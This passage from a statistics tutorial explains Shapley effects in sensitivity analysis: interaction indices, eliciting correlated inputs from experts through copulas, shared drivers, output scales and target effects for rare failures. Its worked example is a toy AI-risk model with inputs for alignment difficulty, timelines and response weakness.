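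The excess comes from the case in which the analyst knows $X_2$ but not $X_1$. Learning $X_3$ then determines the product $X_2X_3$ and also gives information about $X_1$. The first-order index covers only the case in which no other input is known, so $X_3$ alone cannot determine the product. The total index covers only the case in which $X_1$ is already known, so $X_3$ adds no information about it. An analyst therefore cannot use the two Sobol indices as bounds on the Shapley effect when inputs are correlated and interact.

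A single effect doesn't reveal whether an input earned its credit through interaction or through dependence, a limitation that Monteiro and colleagues also list. Two independent inputs that the model multiplies get 50% each, and so do two perfectly correlated inputs that it adds. Rabitti and Borgonovo (2019), in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, proposed a companion index for this purpose. (The Owen in its name is the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who generalized the Shapley value in 1972, and not Art Owen.) For a pair of inputs i and j, the index averages

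$$S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{u \cup \{i,j\}} - S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{u \cup \{i\}} - S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{u \cup \{j\}} + S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{u}$$

over the sets u of other inputs, again with equal total weight for each size of set. This is how much more the two inputs add together than they add separately. A positive value indicates synergy, and a negative value means that the inputs partly replace each other.

The Shapley-Owen index is +100% for the product of two independent inputs and −100% for the sum of two identical ones, so it distinguishes two cases that the Shapley effects do not. For D and T, it is −40.6% at correlation 0.5 but +18.8% at correlation −0.5, even though the equation only adds them, with no interaction. The index is positive at −0.5 because T alone does not help predict Y, but T explains 0.75 units of variance once D is known. Shorter timelines raise the score directly, but they are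 also correlated with easier alignment, which lowers the expected score by the same amount. A positive Shapley-Owen index shows that two inputs explain more variance together than separately, but the analyst has to examine the model to find out whether they interact in it.

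## Specifying the dependence between elicited inputs

Every share of variance in the three-factor example depends on the correlation between alignment difficulty and the shortness of timelines, and the 0.5 used so far is an assumption. Engineers can often estimate a correlation from past measurements, but an analyst who builds a model from expert judgement usually can't, because nobody has data from many worlds that differ in alignment difficulty and timelines. The analyst then has to elicit the dependence from experts, as with the distributions of the individual inputs. Leaving the dependence out is also an assumption, because it treats the inputs as independent.

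### How much the ranking depends on the correlation

If D and T have correlation ρ, the variance of Y is 6 + 4ρ. The Gaussian formula gives D a contribution of 4 + 2ρ − 1.5ρ² and T a contribution of 1 + 2ρ + 1.5ρ², while R always contributes 1. Dividing by the variance gives these Shapley effects:

| Correlation of D and T | Variance of Y | D | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 65.6% | 9.4% | 25.0% |
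| 0 | 6 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 62.9% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 57.8% | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 51.7% | 37.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 50.4% | 38.7% | 10.9% |

T contributes more than R when their correlation ρ is positive and less when it is negative, because T's contribution minus R's is ρ(2 + 1.5ρ), which has the same sign as ρ at any possible correlation. If ρ is positive, news of short timelines is also bad news about alignment, so it moves the best guess of Y further. If ρ is negative, the same news is good news about alignment, which partly cancels its effect on that guess.

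First place depends much less on the correlation. D's contribution exceeds T's by 3(1 − ρ²), so D leads T at every correlation short of ±1, and it falls behind R only when ρ is below about −0.90. An analyst who wants only to identify the most important input may therefore need only a rough idea of the correlation. To choose between T and R for second place, she needs to know its sign, so it is worth asking experts for the sign and their reasons before asking for a number.

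### From beliefs to a joint distribution

Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe a method that asks for little. Experts give a distribution for each input and a rank correlation for each pair. A rank correlation (here Spearman's) is the correlation between the percentiles of two inputs, so it stays the same if someone restates an input in log years. The analyst then joins the distributions with a normal copula, which gives the inputs the same pattern of dependence as a multivariate normal distribution. To draw a sample, she draws correlated normal variables, converts each to its percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the distribution of the corresponding input. The normal variables need a slightly larger correlation ρ than the rank correlation r that the experts gave:

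$$\rho = 2 \sin\left(\frac{\pi r}{6}\right)$$

The correlation of 0.5 in the example corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48. The method works only for relationships in which one input tends either to rise or to fall throughout as the other increases. If alignment were hardest at both very short and very long timelines, the rank correlation could be zero despite a strong dependence.

Experts who are not used to correlations can answer conditional questions instead. A common one is "Suppose alignment turns out to be harder than your median estimate. What is the probability that timelines are also shorter than your median estimate?" An expert who thinks the two are independent will answer 50%. Under a normal copula, an answer of p corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(p − 0.5)), so the example's correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an answer of two thirds. The correlation rises steeply with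 p, from 0.31 at an answer of 60% to 0.71 at 75%, which raises the Shapley effect for T from 24% to 36%.

In another version, the expert estimates a percentile. In Clemen and Reilly's illustration, a man's height is at the 70th percentile, and the expert estimates that his weight is at the 60th. His height is 20 points above the middle and his weight only 10, so the rank correlation is 0.5. They also describe asking for a concordance probability, which here is the probability that the lighter of two randomly chosen men is also the shorter. This is easy to imagine for men, but they admit that it becomes awkward for one-time events. For a single endangered population of tree frogs, the expert would have to imagine two independent populations, each with its own size and temperature. Timelines and alignment difficulty have the same problem, because there is only one future.

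The alternative is to model the reason for the dependence. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes how an analyst can add auxiliary variables whose uncertainty is easier to judge, preferably independent of each other, and derive the correlation between the original inputs from them. In its example, the costs of a project's activities are correlated because the same environmental conditions affect several of them. Such a variable is a shared driver, a quantity that influences two or more inputs and so makes them correlated. The pace of progress in AI capabilities could be a shared driver of D and T. If D, T and the pace are jointly normal, and D and T are independent at any given pace, the correlation between D and T is the product of their correlations with the pace.

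A driver that has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two inputs gives them a correlation of only 0.25, the product of the two, so naming a plausible common cause does not by itself justify a high correlation. The method also reduces the number of questions, because ten inputs form 45 pairs but have only ten links to a single driver. However, the structure is rigid, since one driver cannot represent a direct influence of D on T or another cause that they share.

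Experts may not be able to judge the inputs at all. Werner and colleagues report that experts in the nuclear sector refused to assess certain transfer coefficients directly. Analysts can then ask experts about observable outputs of the model and work backwards to a joint distribution of the inputs that would produce their answers, a method called probabilistic inversion. Usually either many joint distributions fit or none does, and the analyst needs a further criterion, such as maximum entropy, to choose one.

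Most studies choose a structure of causes. Bayesian networks account for 61% of the elicited models in the 53 case-study publications that Werner and colleagues reviewed. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it directly, and a conditional distribution for each quantity given the ones that point to it. A simple example is a shared driver with arrows to D and T.

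### How well people judge dependence

Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns, using a direct question about the correlation, the concordance question and the percentile question. The average absolute error was about 0.25 with each method. For the Standard & Poor's 500 and the Dow Jones index, whose returns had a correlation of 0.95, the average answers were only 0.77 to 0.81. The errors were largest, just above 0.3, for two unrelated companies whose returns had a correlation of 0.17.

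*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six elicitation methods in two experiments and found that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate, was the easiest for participants, and avoided the mathematically inconsistent answers that some other methods produced. Werner and colleagues report that asking for conditional probabilities came fourth in accuracy, and that asking for joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities are in the lowest tenth of their ranges, came last. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging over several experts or several methods improves accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before.

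More complicated dependence structures are harder to elicit. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked nine graduate students and five researchers how sulphur dioxide emissions from groups of power stations relate to fine particles in the air of Alabama. For the conditional questions, participants had to suppose that emissions from five groups were all above their medians and then judge the particle concentration. For the ratio questions, they gave one rank correlation directly and the ratios of the others to it. The average error was 0.23 for the ratio questions on a model fitted to the real data. It was between 0.43 and 0.49 for the conditional questions on that model and for both methods on an altered model, which is large enough that an elicited correlation could easily have the wrong sign.

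Skill at judging single quantities did not carry over to judging dependence. One participant judged single quantities so well that a standard performance-based scheme would have given this person all the weight in their group. Yet the same participant's correlation matrices were 0.88 and 0.93 away from the true ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum), while the best participant came within 0.13. Weighting people by their accuracy on dependence worked much better, but Morales-Nápoles and colleagues chose the cut-off for the weights using the same data on which they scored the result, so the reported improvement is probably too large.

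These errors can make an elicited correlation too high or too low. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, list several biases that could inflate it. People overestimate a conditional probability when they see a causal story behind it. They match an extreme value on one scale with an equally extreme value on another, without allowing for the imperfect link between the two. They also confuse the probability of X given Y with that of Y given X. Yet the business students underestimated the two strongest correlations. An analyst therefore has no general correction to apply, and does better to ask experts for their reasons and for scenarios in which the relationship would run the other way.

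These experiments used share prices, body weights and air pollution because they needed questions with known answers. Judgments about a one-off future can't be checked in this way, and there is little reason to expect smaller errors in them. An error of 0.25 in either direction is a sensible minimum to test. If experts put the correlation between D and T at 0.5, the range to test is 0.25 to 0.75. T's effect then ranges from 22.8% to 37.2% and is larger than R's throughout. If they put the correlation at 0.2, the range includes negative values, and it is unclear whether T or R has the larger effect.

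### Checks on the answers

A set of pairwise correlations can be impossible even if each is plausible by itself. Suppose an expert gives a correlation of 0.8 both for D and T and for T and R. Because D and R both follow T closely, they must also follow each other to some extent, with a correlation of at least 0.28. A correlation of zero between D and R would imply a negative variance for some weighted sum of the three inputs. The correlation matrix must be positive definite, which software checks by confirming that all the eigenvalues are positive.

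The analyst should check that the correlation matrix is valid after converting the rank correlations to normal correlations. Rank correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 form a valid matrix, but they convert to 0.813, 0.813 and 0.313, which do not. Clemen and Reilly varied the four non-zero correlations among four inputs in an example about buying an aircraft. They raised each correlation by 0.25, lowered it by 0.25 or left it unchanged, and five of the 81 resulting matrices were invalid. An algorithm can replace an invalid matrix with a nearby valid one, but the experts should see the new correlations because they may disagree with them.

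A valid matrix can still misrepresent what an expert believes. The analyst can check this by deriving some conditional quantiles from the joint distribution and showing them to the expert. With a correlation of 0.5, if alignment difficulty turned out to be at its 90th percentile, the median for the shortness of timelines would rise to its 74th percentile, with an 80% range from the 32nd to the 96th. With a correlation of 0.8, the median would be at the 85th percentile and the range would start at the 60th. If an expert objects that timelines could easily be long even if alignment were very hard, 0.8 is too high to represent that expert's beliefs. The check also catches experts who assume that if one input is at its 90th percentile, the other will be too, which would be right only if the correlation were 1.

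The conditional quantiles in the middle of the distribution give little information about extremes. Under a normal copula with correlation 0.5, if D is in its top 5%, T has a 24% chance of being in its own top 5%. For the top 1%, the chance falls to 13%, and it keeps falling towards zero further out. A Gumbel copula with the same Kendall rank correlation, one third, gives 44% and 42% because high extremes cluster more strongly under it, a property called tail dependence. (Kendall's measure is the probability that two random cases rank the same way on both inputs, minus the probability that they don't.) Werner and colleagues cite the widespread use of the normal copula in finance before the 2008 crash as a warning against choosing a copula family without justification.

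Someone who suspects that the same disaster would push both inputs to their limits should therefore ask about the tails separately. Werner and colleagues describe a method by Arbenz and Canestraro, who worked with actuaries. The expert lists the events that could make the first quantity extreme, then judges how likely each is to be the cause and how likely each would be to make the second quantity extreme as well. If runaway progress would cause extreme alignment difficulty in half of the cases, and would lead to extremely short timelines 60% of the time, that event alone contributes 30 percentage points to the conditional probability, already more than the normal copula gives at the 5% level.

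### Beliefs within a person and answers across a panel

In both of their surveys, Werner and colleagues define dependence as a property of one expert's beliefs. Two quantities are dependent for an expert if learning about one would change what she believes about the other. Analysts can easily calculate the correlation between best guesses across a panel of experts, but this instead shows whether people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to another.

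The correlation within each expert's beliefs and the correlation across experts' answers can have opposite signs. For example, every member of a panel might believe that faster progress would bring powerful systems sooner and also make alignment harder, giving each a correlation of 0.5 between D and T. Some members are optimistic about technology in general, and expect powerful systems soon and easy alignment. Others expect slow progress on both. Short timelines then go with easy alignment across the panel, and the correlation between the answers could be −0.5. An analyst who used that figure would report Shapley effects of 9.4% for T and 25% for R, whereas each member's own beliefs would support 29.7% and 12.5%.

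A Shapley effect depends on how far the best guess of Y moves when someone with a single set of beliefs learns an input, so the analysis needs the dependence between inputs within each expert's beliefs. To combine a panel, the analyst can compute the effects separately for each expert, which shows whether disagreement about the correlation changes the ranking, or she can average the experts' correlation matrices. An average of valid matrices is always valid, but it can lose structure on which all the experts agreed. For example, two experts might both believe that D and T are independent given a shared driver. If one gives D and T each a correlation of 0.9 with the driver, and the other gives 0.1, their correlations between D and T are 0.81 and 0.01. In the averaged matrix, D and T each have a correlation of 0.5 with the driver and 0.41 with each other. Independence given the driver would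 require a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between them, so the averaged matrix no longer has the property on which both experts agreed.

The correlation across the panel's answers does matter if the analyst adopts a mixture of the experts' distributions as her own. She then believes that one expert is right but doesn't know which, and which one it is affects both inputs. The covariance in the mixture is the average of the experts' own covariances plus the covariance between their means. If disagreement accounts for half of the variance of both D and T, a correlation of 0.5 within each expert's distribution and one of −0.5 between their means cancel, and the mixture has a correlation of zero. Using the panel's correlation alone would be correct only if the experts had no uncertainty of their own.

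### A shared driver as an input

Suppose an analyst has modelled the driver explicitly, and now has to decide whether to include it among the inputs. Let Z be the pace of progress in AI capabilities, a standard normal variable with a correlation of 0.707 (the square root of one half) with both D and T, which are independent given Z. They can then be written as

$$D = \frac{Z + E_D}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad T = \frac{Z + E_T}{\sqrt{2}}$$

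Here $E_D$ and $E_T$ are standard normal remainders, independent of each other, of Z and of R. The correlation between D and T is 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, as before, and the variance of Y is still 8.

One option is to keep the equation Y = R + 2D + T and list Z as a fourth input. Z is then an exogenous input, one that the equation does not use although it may be correlated with inputs that it does use. R still contributes 1 in any order, so only the explained variances of 2D + T matter:

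| Known inputs | Explained variance of 2D + T |
|---|---|
| Z | 4.5 |
| D | 6.25 |
| T | 4 |
| D and Z | 6.5 |
| T and Z | 5 |
| D and T, with or without Z | 7 |

Knowing Z alone, the analyst expects 2D + T to be 3Z/√2, which has variance 4.5. Knowing D and Z, she is still unsure only about T, which has a variance of 0.5 once Z is fixed, so 6.5 of the 7 units are explained. Knowing T and Z, she is unsure about 2D, which has a remaining variance of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The three-input weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 then give these contributions:

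$$\begin{aligned}
D &: \tfrac{6.25}{3} + \tfrac{7 - 4}{6} + \tfrac{6.5 - 4.5}{6} + \tfrac{7 - 5}{3} = 3.583 \\
T &: \tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{7 - 6.25}{6} + \tfrac{5 - 4.5}{6} + \tfrac{7 - 6.5}{3} = 1.708 \\
Z &: \tfrac{4.5}{3} + \tfrac{6.5 - 6.25}{6} + \tfrac{5 - 4}{6} + \tfrac{7 - 7}{3} = 1.708
\end{aligned}$$

Divided by 8, these are 44.8% for D and 21.4% each for T and Z. (T and Z tie only because D has a coefficient of exactly 2.)

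The other option is to replace D and T in the equation by their independent parts:

$$Y = R + \frac{3}{\sqrt{2}} Z + \sqrt{2}\,E_D + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} E_T$$

The four terms have variances of 1, 4.5, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 8. The inputs are now independent and there are no interactions, so each input's first-order index, total index and Shapley effect are equal.

| Input | Z not listed | Z as a fourth input | Independent parts |
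|---|---|---|---|
| Z, pace of progress | – | 21.4% | 56.25% |
| D, or its remainder | 57.8% | 44.8% | 25% |
| T, or its remainder | 29.7% | 21.4% | 6.25% |
| R, weakness of the response | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

All three columns describe the same random Y, so the choice between them depends on what the analyst could learn and what she wants to know. If nobody could study the pace of progress separately, or no decision depends on it, she can leave Z out and treat D and T as correlated. She has to do this if the experts gave a correlation without explaining it.

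Listing Z as a fourth input suits a funder choosing between separate studies of the pace of progress, alignment difficulty and timelines, any of which might finish first. Z's 21.4% share comes only from the information it provides about D and T, and its total index is zero. Iooss and Prieur give a simpler case: if Y equals one standard normal input, a second input with correlation ρ to it still gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. Researchers disagree about whether such credit is a fault of the index. Adding Z to the list reduces the credit given to D and T even though the model has not changed, so the analyst should have a reason for including Z beyond its usefulness in the elicitation.

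The independent parts are right for asking where the uncertainty comes from. They give Z all the variance it explains when the analyst learns it first, and give D and T only what they add afterwards. This is reasonable if the pace of progress influences the other two and not the reverse. But the 25% is then the share due to how much harder or easier alignment is than expected at that pace of progress, not to alignment difficulty as a whole. An analyst who reported it as the importance of D would understate D by more than half compared with the first column.

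An analyst can always rewrite continuous inputs as independent ones, even without a shared driver. Iooss and Prieur describe a standard method, the Rosenblatt transform, which replaces the first input by its percentile in its own distribution and each later input by its percentile in its conditional distribution given the earlier ones. The result depends on the order of the inputs, and the mathematics alone gives no reason to put a particular quantity first. A credible shared driver gives the analyst such a reason.

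The analyst can also group the dependent inputs and report one share for D and T together. Under all three descriptions, the group accounts for 87.5% of the variance and R for the other 12.5%, as long as Z and the remainders belong to the group. The group also ranks above R at every possible correlation between D and T, although R's share falls from 25% at a correlation of −0.5 to 10.9% at 0.8. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because analysts may need indices for the individual inputs. Grouping is still a good choice if a single research programme would study both inputs anyway, or if the experts' answers about the correlation are too poor to support dividing the share between D and T.

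### Uncertain distribution parameters in a flood model

Shared drivers also enter a model whenever the analyst is unsure about the distribution of an input. To test an estimation algorithm, Hirono and Goda model the highest water level of a river over two periods. They draw each period's flood load from a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for annual maxima, truncated at 500 and 3,000. The location and scale of this distribution are also uncertain. In the version with wider ranges, the location is uniformly distributed between 700 and 1,300 and the scale between 325 and 775. The loads are independent if these two parameters are fixed, but otherwise a large flood in one period makes a large flood in the other more likely.

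The equation for the water level contains the two loads and five hydraulic quantities, such as the level of the riverbed and the width of the river, but not the location and scale parameters. The parameters' total indices are therefore exactly zero, but their Shapley effects are positive. Hirono and Goda estimate 0.908% for the location (standard error 0.321 percentage points) and 0.938% for the scale (standard error 0.353). Both estimates are more than two and a half standard errors above zero, though the difference between them is far too small to rank the two parameters. With ranges a third as wide, Hirono and Goda could not resolve the effects. Each load accounts for roughly 21% to 23% of the variance.

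These effects are much smaller than the 21.4% for Z because knowing the parameters does little to predict any particular flood. The location has a standard deviation of about 173 over its wider range, while a Gumbel load with a scale of 550, the middle of the scale's range, has a standard deviation of about 700 before the cut-offs. Even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would therefore be very unsure about the next flood. Z, by contrast, accounts for half of the variance of both D and T.

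An analyst could rewrite this model too, to separate poor knowledge of the flood distribution from the chance variation of floods. Each load becomes a function of the two parameters and a separate random percentile, all of them independent. Better data could reduce the uncertainty about the parameters, but research could not reveal the percentile of a future flood in advance. Ordinary Sobol indices would then show how much of the variance comes from the parameters and how much from the percentiles.

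## Choosing the output: risk, log risk or crossing a threshold

So far, the output Y in the three-factor example has been the logarithm of the risk. The analyst could instead use the risk itself, or only whether it exceeds a chosen tolerance level. Restating an input on another scale leaves every Shapley effect unchanged, but transforming the output does not, unless the transformation only shifts the output or multiplies it by a constant. On the log scale, a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.2% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. On the risk scale, the second rise is 100 times as large as the first, and 10,000 times as large when differences are squared to compute the variance.

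*An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) treats it as a defect that variance-based measures change when the analyst takes the logarithm of the output, since the logarithm doesn't change the information that the predictors carry. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, warn that measures without this invariance can mislead analysts who transform the output to make estimation easier. Variance-based Shapley effects lack it too, so the analyst has to choose the output for its meaning before computing them.

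### A product of two lognormal factors

Owen and Prieur derive the exact effects for the exponential of a weighted sum of two Gaussian inputs. Leave R aside for the moment, so that the log risk is 2D + T. The risk is then the product of $e^{2D}$ and $e^{T}$, two lognormal factors (quantities whose logarithms are normal). With only two inputs, D's Shapley effect depends on nothing but the two first-order indices:

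$$\mathrm{Sh}_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + S_D - S_T\right)$$

On the log scale, the variance at correlation 0 is 5, of which D explains 4 and T explains 1. D's Shapley effect is ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.2) = 80%. At correlation 0.5, the variance is 7. D alone explains 6.25 of it and T alone explains 4, so D's effect falls to ½(1 + 0.893 − 0.571) = 66.1%.

For the risk itself, let V be the variance of the log risk and $v_u$ the part of it that a set of inputs u explains. Once the analyst knows the inputs in u, the log risk is normal with remaining variance $V - v_u$. If m is her best guess at the log risk, her best guess at the risk is $e^{m + (V - v_u)/2}$. The variance of that guess is $e^{V}(e^{v_u} - 1)$, and the variance of the risk is $e^{V}(e^{V} - 1)$, so

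$$S_u^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{e^{v_u} - 1}{e^{V} - 1}$$

At correlation 0, D alone explains $(e^4 - 1)/(e^5 - 1)$ = 53.6/147.4 = 36.4% of the variance of the risk, and T alone explains 1.7/147.4 = 1.2%. D's Shapley effect is 67.6%. At correlation 0.5, D alone explains 517.0/1095.6 = 47.2% and T alone explains 53.6/1095.6 = 4.9%. D's Shapley effect is then 71.1%.

| Output | Correlation | D alone explains | T alone explains | Shapley effect of D | Shapley effect of T |
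|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log risk | 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Log risk | 0.5 | 89.3% | 57.1% | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Risk | 0 | 36.4% | 1.2% | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Risk | 0.5 | 47.2% | 4.9% | 71.1% | 28.9% |

The correlation thus brings the two effects closer together on the log scale and moves them further apart on the risk scale. Nearly all the variance of the risk comes from rare cases in which the product is very large, and the analyst has to know the log risk quite precisely to recognise one. As a rule of thumb, a set of inputs that leaves w units of log variance unexplained explains about $e^{-w}$ of the variance of the risk. The correlation lowers w from 1 to 0.75 for D, and from 4 to 3 for T. What T reveals about D adds a lot to T's effect on the log scale but little on the risk scale, because someone who knows only T is still typically wrong about the risk by a factor of 5.7.

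D's effect on the risk rises to a peak of 73.6% at a correlation of about 0.73, then falls to 50% at a correlation of 1. (Owen and Prieur's formula gives 72.2% at −0.5, which does not quite agree with their statement that the sign of the correlation makes no difference here.) Owen and Prieur also point out that when the factors are independent, the size of the larger coefficient hardly matters to D's effect on the risk. If D's coefficient were 8 instead of 2, D would account for 98.5% of the variance of the log risk but only 68.4% of the variance of the risk.

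When R is included, it ranks above T for the risk but below T for the log risk. With a correlation of 0.5 between D and T, the effects on the risk are 51.2% for D, 26.6% for R and 22.2% for T, whereas on the log risk T had 29.7% and R had 12.5%. Knowing R alone explains less than 0.1% of the variance of the risk, but R adds 63% if the analyst learns it last, because she cannot determine an extreme product while one factor is unknown.

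This reversal depends on how wide the uncertainty is. In the example, the log risk has a standard deviation of 2.83, so the risk is typically off by a factor of 17. If every coefficient were half as large, the factor would be about 4. The effects on the log risk would not change, but those on the risk would become 60.6% for D, 23.9% for T and 15.6% for R, with T back in second place. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of how long groundwater stays underground, says the same inputs should matter on both scales. That is reasonable for its output, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of only 0.42.

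### When a few runs carry the variance

Even with two independent factors, about half of the variance of the risk in the example comes from the 1 in 260,000 cases with the highest risk. A simulation with 10,000 runs would probably contain none of these cases, so its estimated effects would describe a much less extreme distribution.

Real models can come close to this. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, examined a model of a hypothetical repository for high-level radioactive waste. Of 3,000 runs, the 25 with the highest peak doses accounted for half of the variance. In a second model, for less radioactive waste, the top-ranked parameter depended on the scale. On the original scale, the rate at which the sealed waste chamber closes up ranked first for most of the simulated period, with a first-order index of up to 0.2. After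 Becker compressed the high doses, the initial permeability of the seal ranked first, with a maximum index between 0.3 and 0.38. This permeability largely determines when the seal fails, and the failure raises the dose by two or three orders of magnitude.

The usual remedy is to take logarithms, which also tends to simplify the analysis. In *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of nanoparticle formation, a log scale dampened the interactions until total and first-order indices were almost equal. But Becker objects that logarithms give too much weight to differences among harmless results. On a log scale, a thousandfold change in a negligible dose counts as much as a thousandfold change that ends at the legal limit. The same problem arises in the three-factor example, where the step from one in a billion to one in a million counts as much as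 the step from 0.1% to 100%. Becker also points out that a dose of zero has no logarithm. He proposes a scale such as $\log_2(1 + y/a)$, which stays close to zero for doses y well below a chosen level a and grows slowly for higher doses, but the analyst has to justify the choice of a.

If the risk is a probability, the lognormal model has another flaw: it allows values above 100%. With a median of 1% and the spread of the three-factor example, about 5% of values would exceed that limit, and they would account for most of the variance. Effects on the risk scale make more sense for an expected loss, which has no such limit. For a probability, the analyst should model the log odds and convert them to probabilities before computing the effects.

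### The probability, the event and the tolerance level

When a model returns the probability of a catastrophe, the analyst can choose among three outputs, which are easy to confuse. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, depending on a disputed input.

Her first possible output is the estimated probability, which has a mean of 10% and a variance of 0.09² = 0.0081. All of this variance reflects lack of knowledge, so it would fall to zero if she settled the dispute.

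Another is the event itself, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. An event with overall probability p has variance p(1 − p), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If P is the estimated probability, the law of total variance splits this into

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(P) + E[P(1-P)]$$

The second term, 0.0819, is the variance due to chance. Settling the dispute would remove only 9% of the total variance, because even someone who knew that the probability was 19% would still not know whether the catastrophe would happen.

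Finally, she can ask whether the estimated probability exceeds a tolerance level, say 5%. The answer is yes for one of her two values and no for the other, so this output has a variance of 0.25. Research could remove all of this variance, as it could for the estimated probability.

If she doesn't treat chance as an input, the event and the estimated probability give the same ranking, since each input explains the same amount of variance in both and only the total variance differs. If she does, the shares depend on how she simulates it. When she uses the same random number to decide the outcome for both values of the disputed input, that input has a Shapley effect of 29.5%. When she draws a separate random number for each value, the effect is 31.8%, although nothing about the catastrophe has changed. She is therefore better off using the estimated probability or the tolerance level.

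### Target Shapley effects

Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, defined the target Shapley effect, a Shapley effect for whether the output crosses a threshold. Engineers call the crossing a failure. For a threshold t with failure probability $p_t = P(Y > t)$, the value function is

$$\text{T-}S_u^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(Y > t \mid X_u)\big)}{p_t(1-p_t)}$$

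and the average over orders is the same as before. The effects are again non-negative and add up to 100%. They do not reveal what makes a failure severe once it has happened, which is the subject of conditional sensitivity analysis.

In engineering models the inputs usually include random quantities, such as next year's peak flow in a river, so crossing the threshold is the event itself. In a model that returns a probability, the crossing is the third output above, and $p_t$ is the probability that the estimate exceeds the tolerance level. This $p_t$ may be very different from the probability of a catastrophe.

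Target effects are the same for risk and log risk, since one crosses its threshold exactly when the other does. In the three-factor example they can be found without simulation, because each target index depends only on the threshold and on the ordinary closed index of the same set. (For a threshold at the median, it is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin S_u^{\mathrm{clo}}$.) With D and T at correlation 0.5, the four outputs compare as follows:

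| Output | D | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log risk | 57.8% | 29.7% | 12.5% |
| Risk | 51.2% | 22.2% | 26.6% |
| Crossing a threshold with probability 50% | 54.5% | 28.0% | 17.5% |
| Crossing a threshold with probability 1% | 53.4% | 24.4% | 22.2% |

R's Shapley effect grows as the threshold becomes harder to reach. A rare crossing usually requires several inputs to take unfavourable values at once, so knowing only some of them seldom reveals that a crossing will happen, and most of the variance is attributed to whichever input the analyst learns last. In the limit, all three effects approach one third. Target effects for very rare events are therefore of little use for identifying the most important input, even if the analyst computes them without error.

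Il Idrissi and colleagues saw such a drift in an epidemic model with 20 independent inputs, in which failure meant a shortage of intensive-care beds. At the less restrictive thresholds, the date lockdown took effect accounted for more than half of the variance. At the highest threshold, which only 2.2% of the 5,000 runs exceeded, each input's effect was close to one twentieth.

Their other application is a simplified flood model with six inputs in three correlated pairs. Failure occurs when the river rises above a dyke 54.5 metres high, which has a probability of 0.45%. From 200,000 simulated cases, they estimated target effects of 24.3% for the peak flow, 22.6% for the friction of the riverbed and 16.7% for the downstream level of the river. The effects of the upstream level and the length and width of the river stretch were about 12% each. Friction ranked a close second, although an earlier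 study of the same model found that flow and downstream level had the most influence on the water level itself.

Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the sizeable shares of the last three inputs to interactions that the threshold creates. This cannot be the main reason for the length's share. The length varies only between 4,990 and 5,010 metres, which by the model's formula changes the height of a flood near the top of the dyke by about 5 millimetres. The length is correlated only with the width, and weakly, and varying the width over its whole range changes the height of such a flood by no more than about 8 centimetres. Most of the length's 12% share is probably estimation error. To measure what the length adds when the other five inputs are known, the estimator compares simulated cases in which those inputs are similar. They are never identical, so differences in flow or friction can determine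 which cases flood, and the estimator wrongly attributes the effect to the length.

### Why rare events are hard to estimate

The 200,000 cases in the flood model contained only about 900 floods. Monteiro and colleagues give the rule that plain simulation needs about $10^{r+2}$ runs to estimate a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ with an error of 10%, or a million runs for a probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating target effects also requires knowing how the failure probability changes when some of the inputs are fixed, and for most of those fixed values a simulation of ordinary size will produce no failures.

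Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, therefore use importance sampling. They draw the inputs from a different distribution that produces many failures, and weight each failure by how much less likely it was under the original distribution. The ideal choice would be the original distribution restricted to failures, but its formula contains the unknown failure probability, so analysts approximate it. Analysts often run such a simulation anyway to estimate the failure probability, and Demange-Chryst and colleagues show how to reuse it to estimate the target effects with no further model runs. This version also relies on comparing similar cases, which become harder to find as the number of inputs grows. Demange-Chryst and colleagues knew of no theoretical study of the resulting bias.

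### Estimation from failure points alone

Monteiro and colleagues avoid these comparisons, with models of more than ten inputs in mind. They need the failure probability, the known distribution of the inputs and one sample of failure points, which are input values that led to a failure. Their starting point is an exact identity:

$$\text{T-}S_u^{\mathrm{clo}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\left(E\!\left[\frac{f_{u \mid F}(X_u)}{f_u(X_u)} \,\middle|\, F\right] - 1\right)$$

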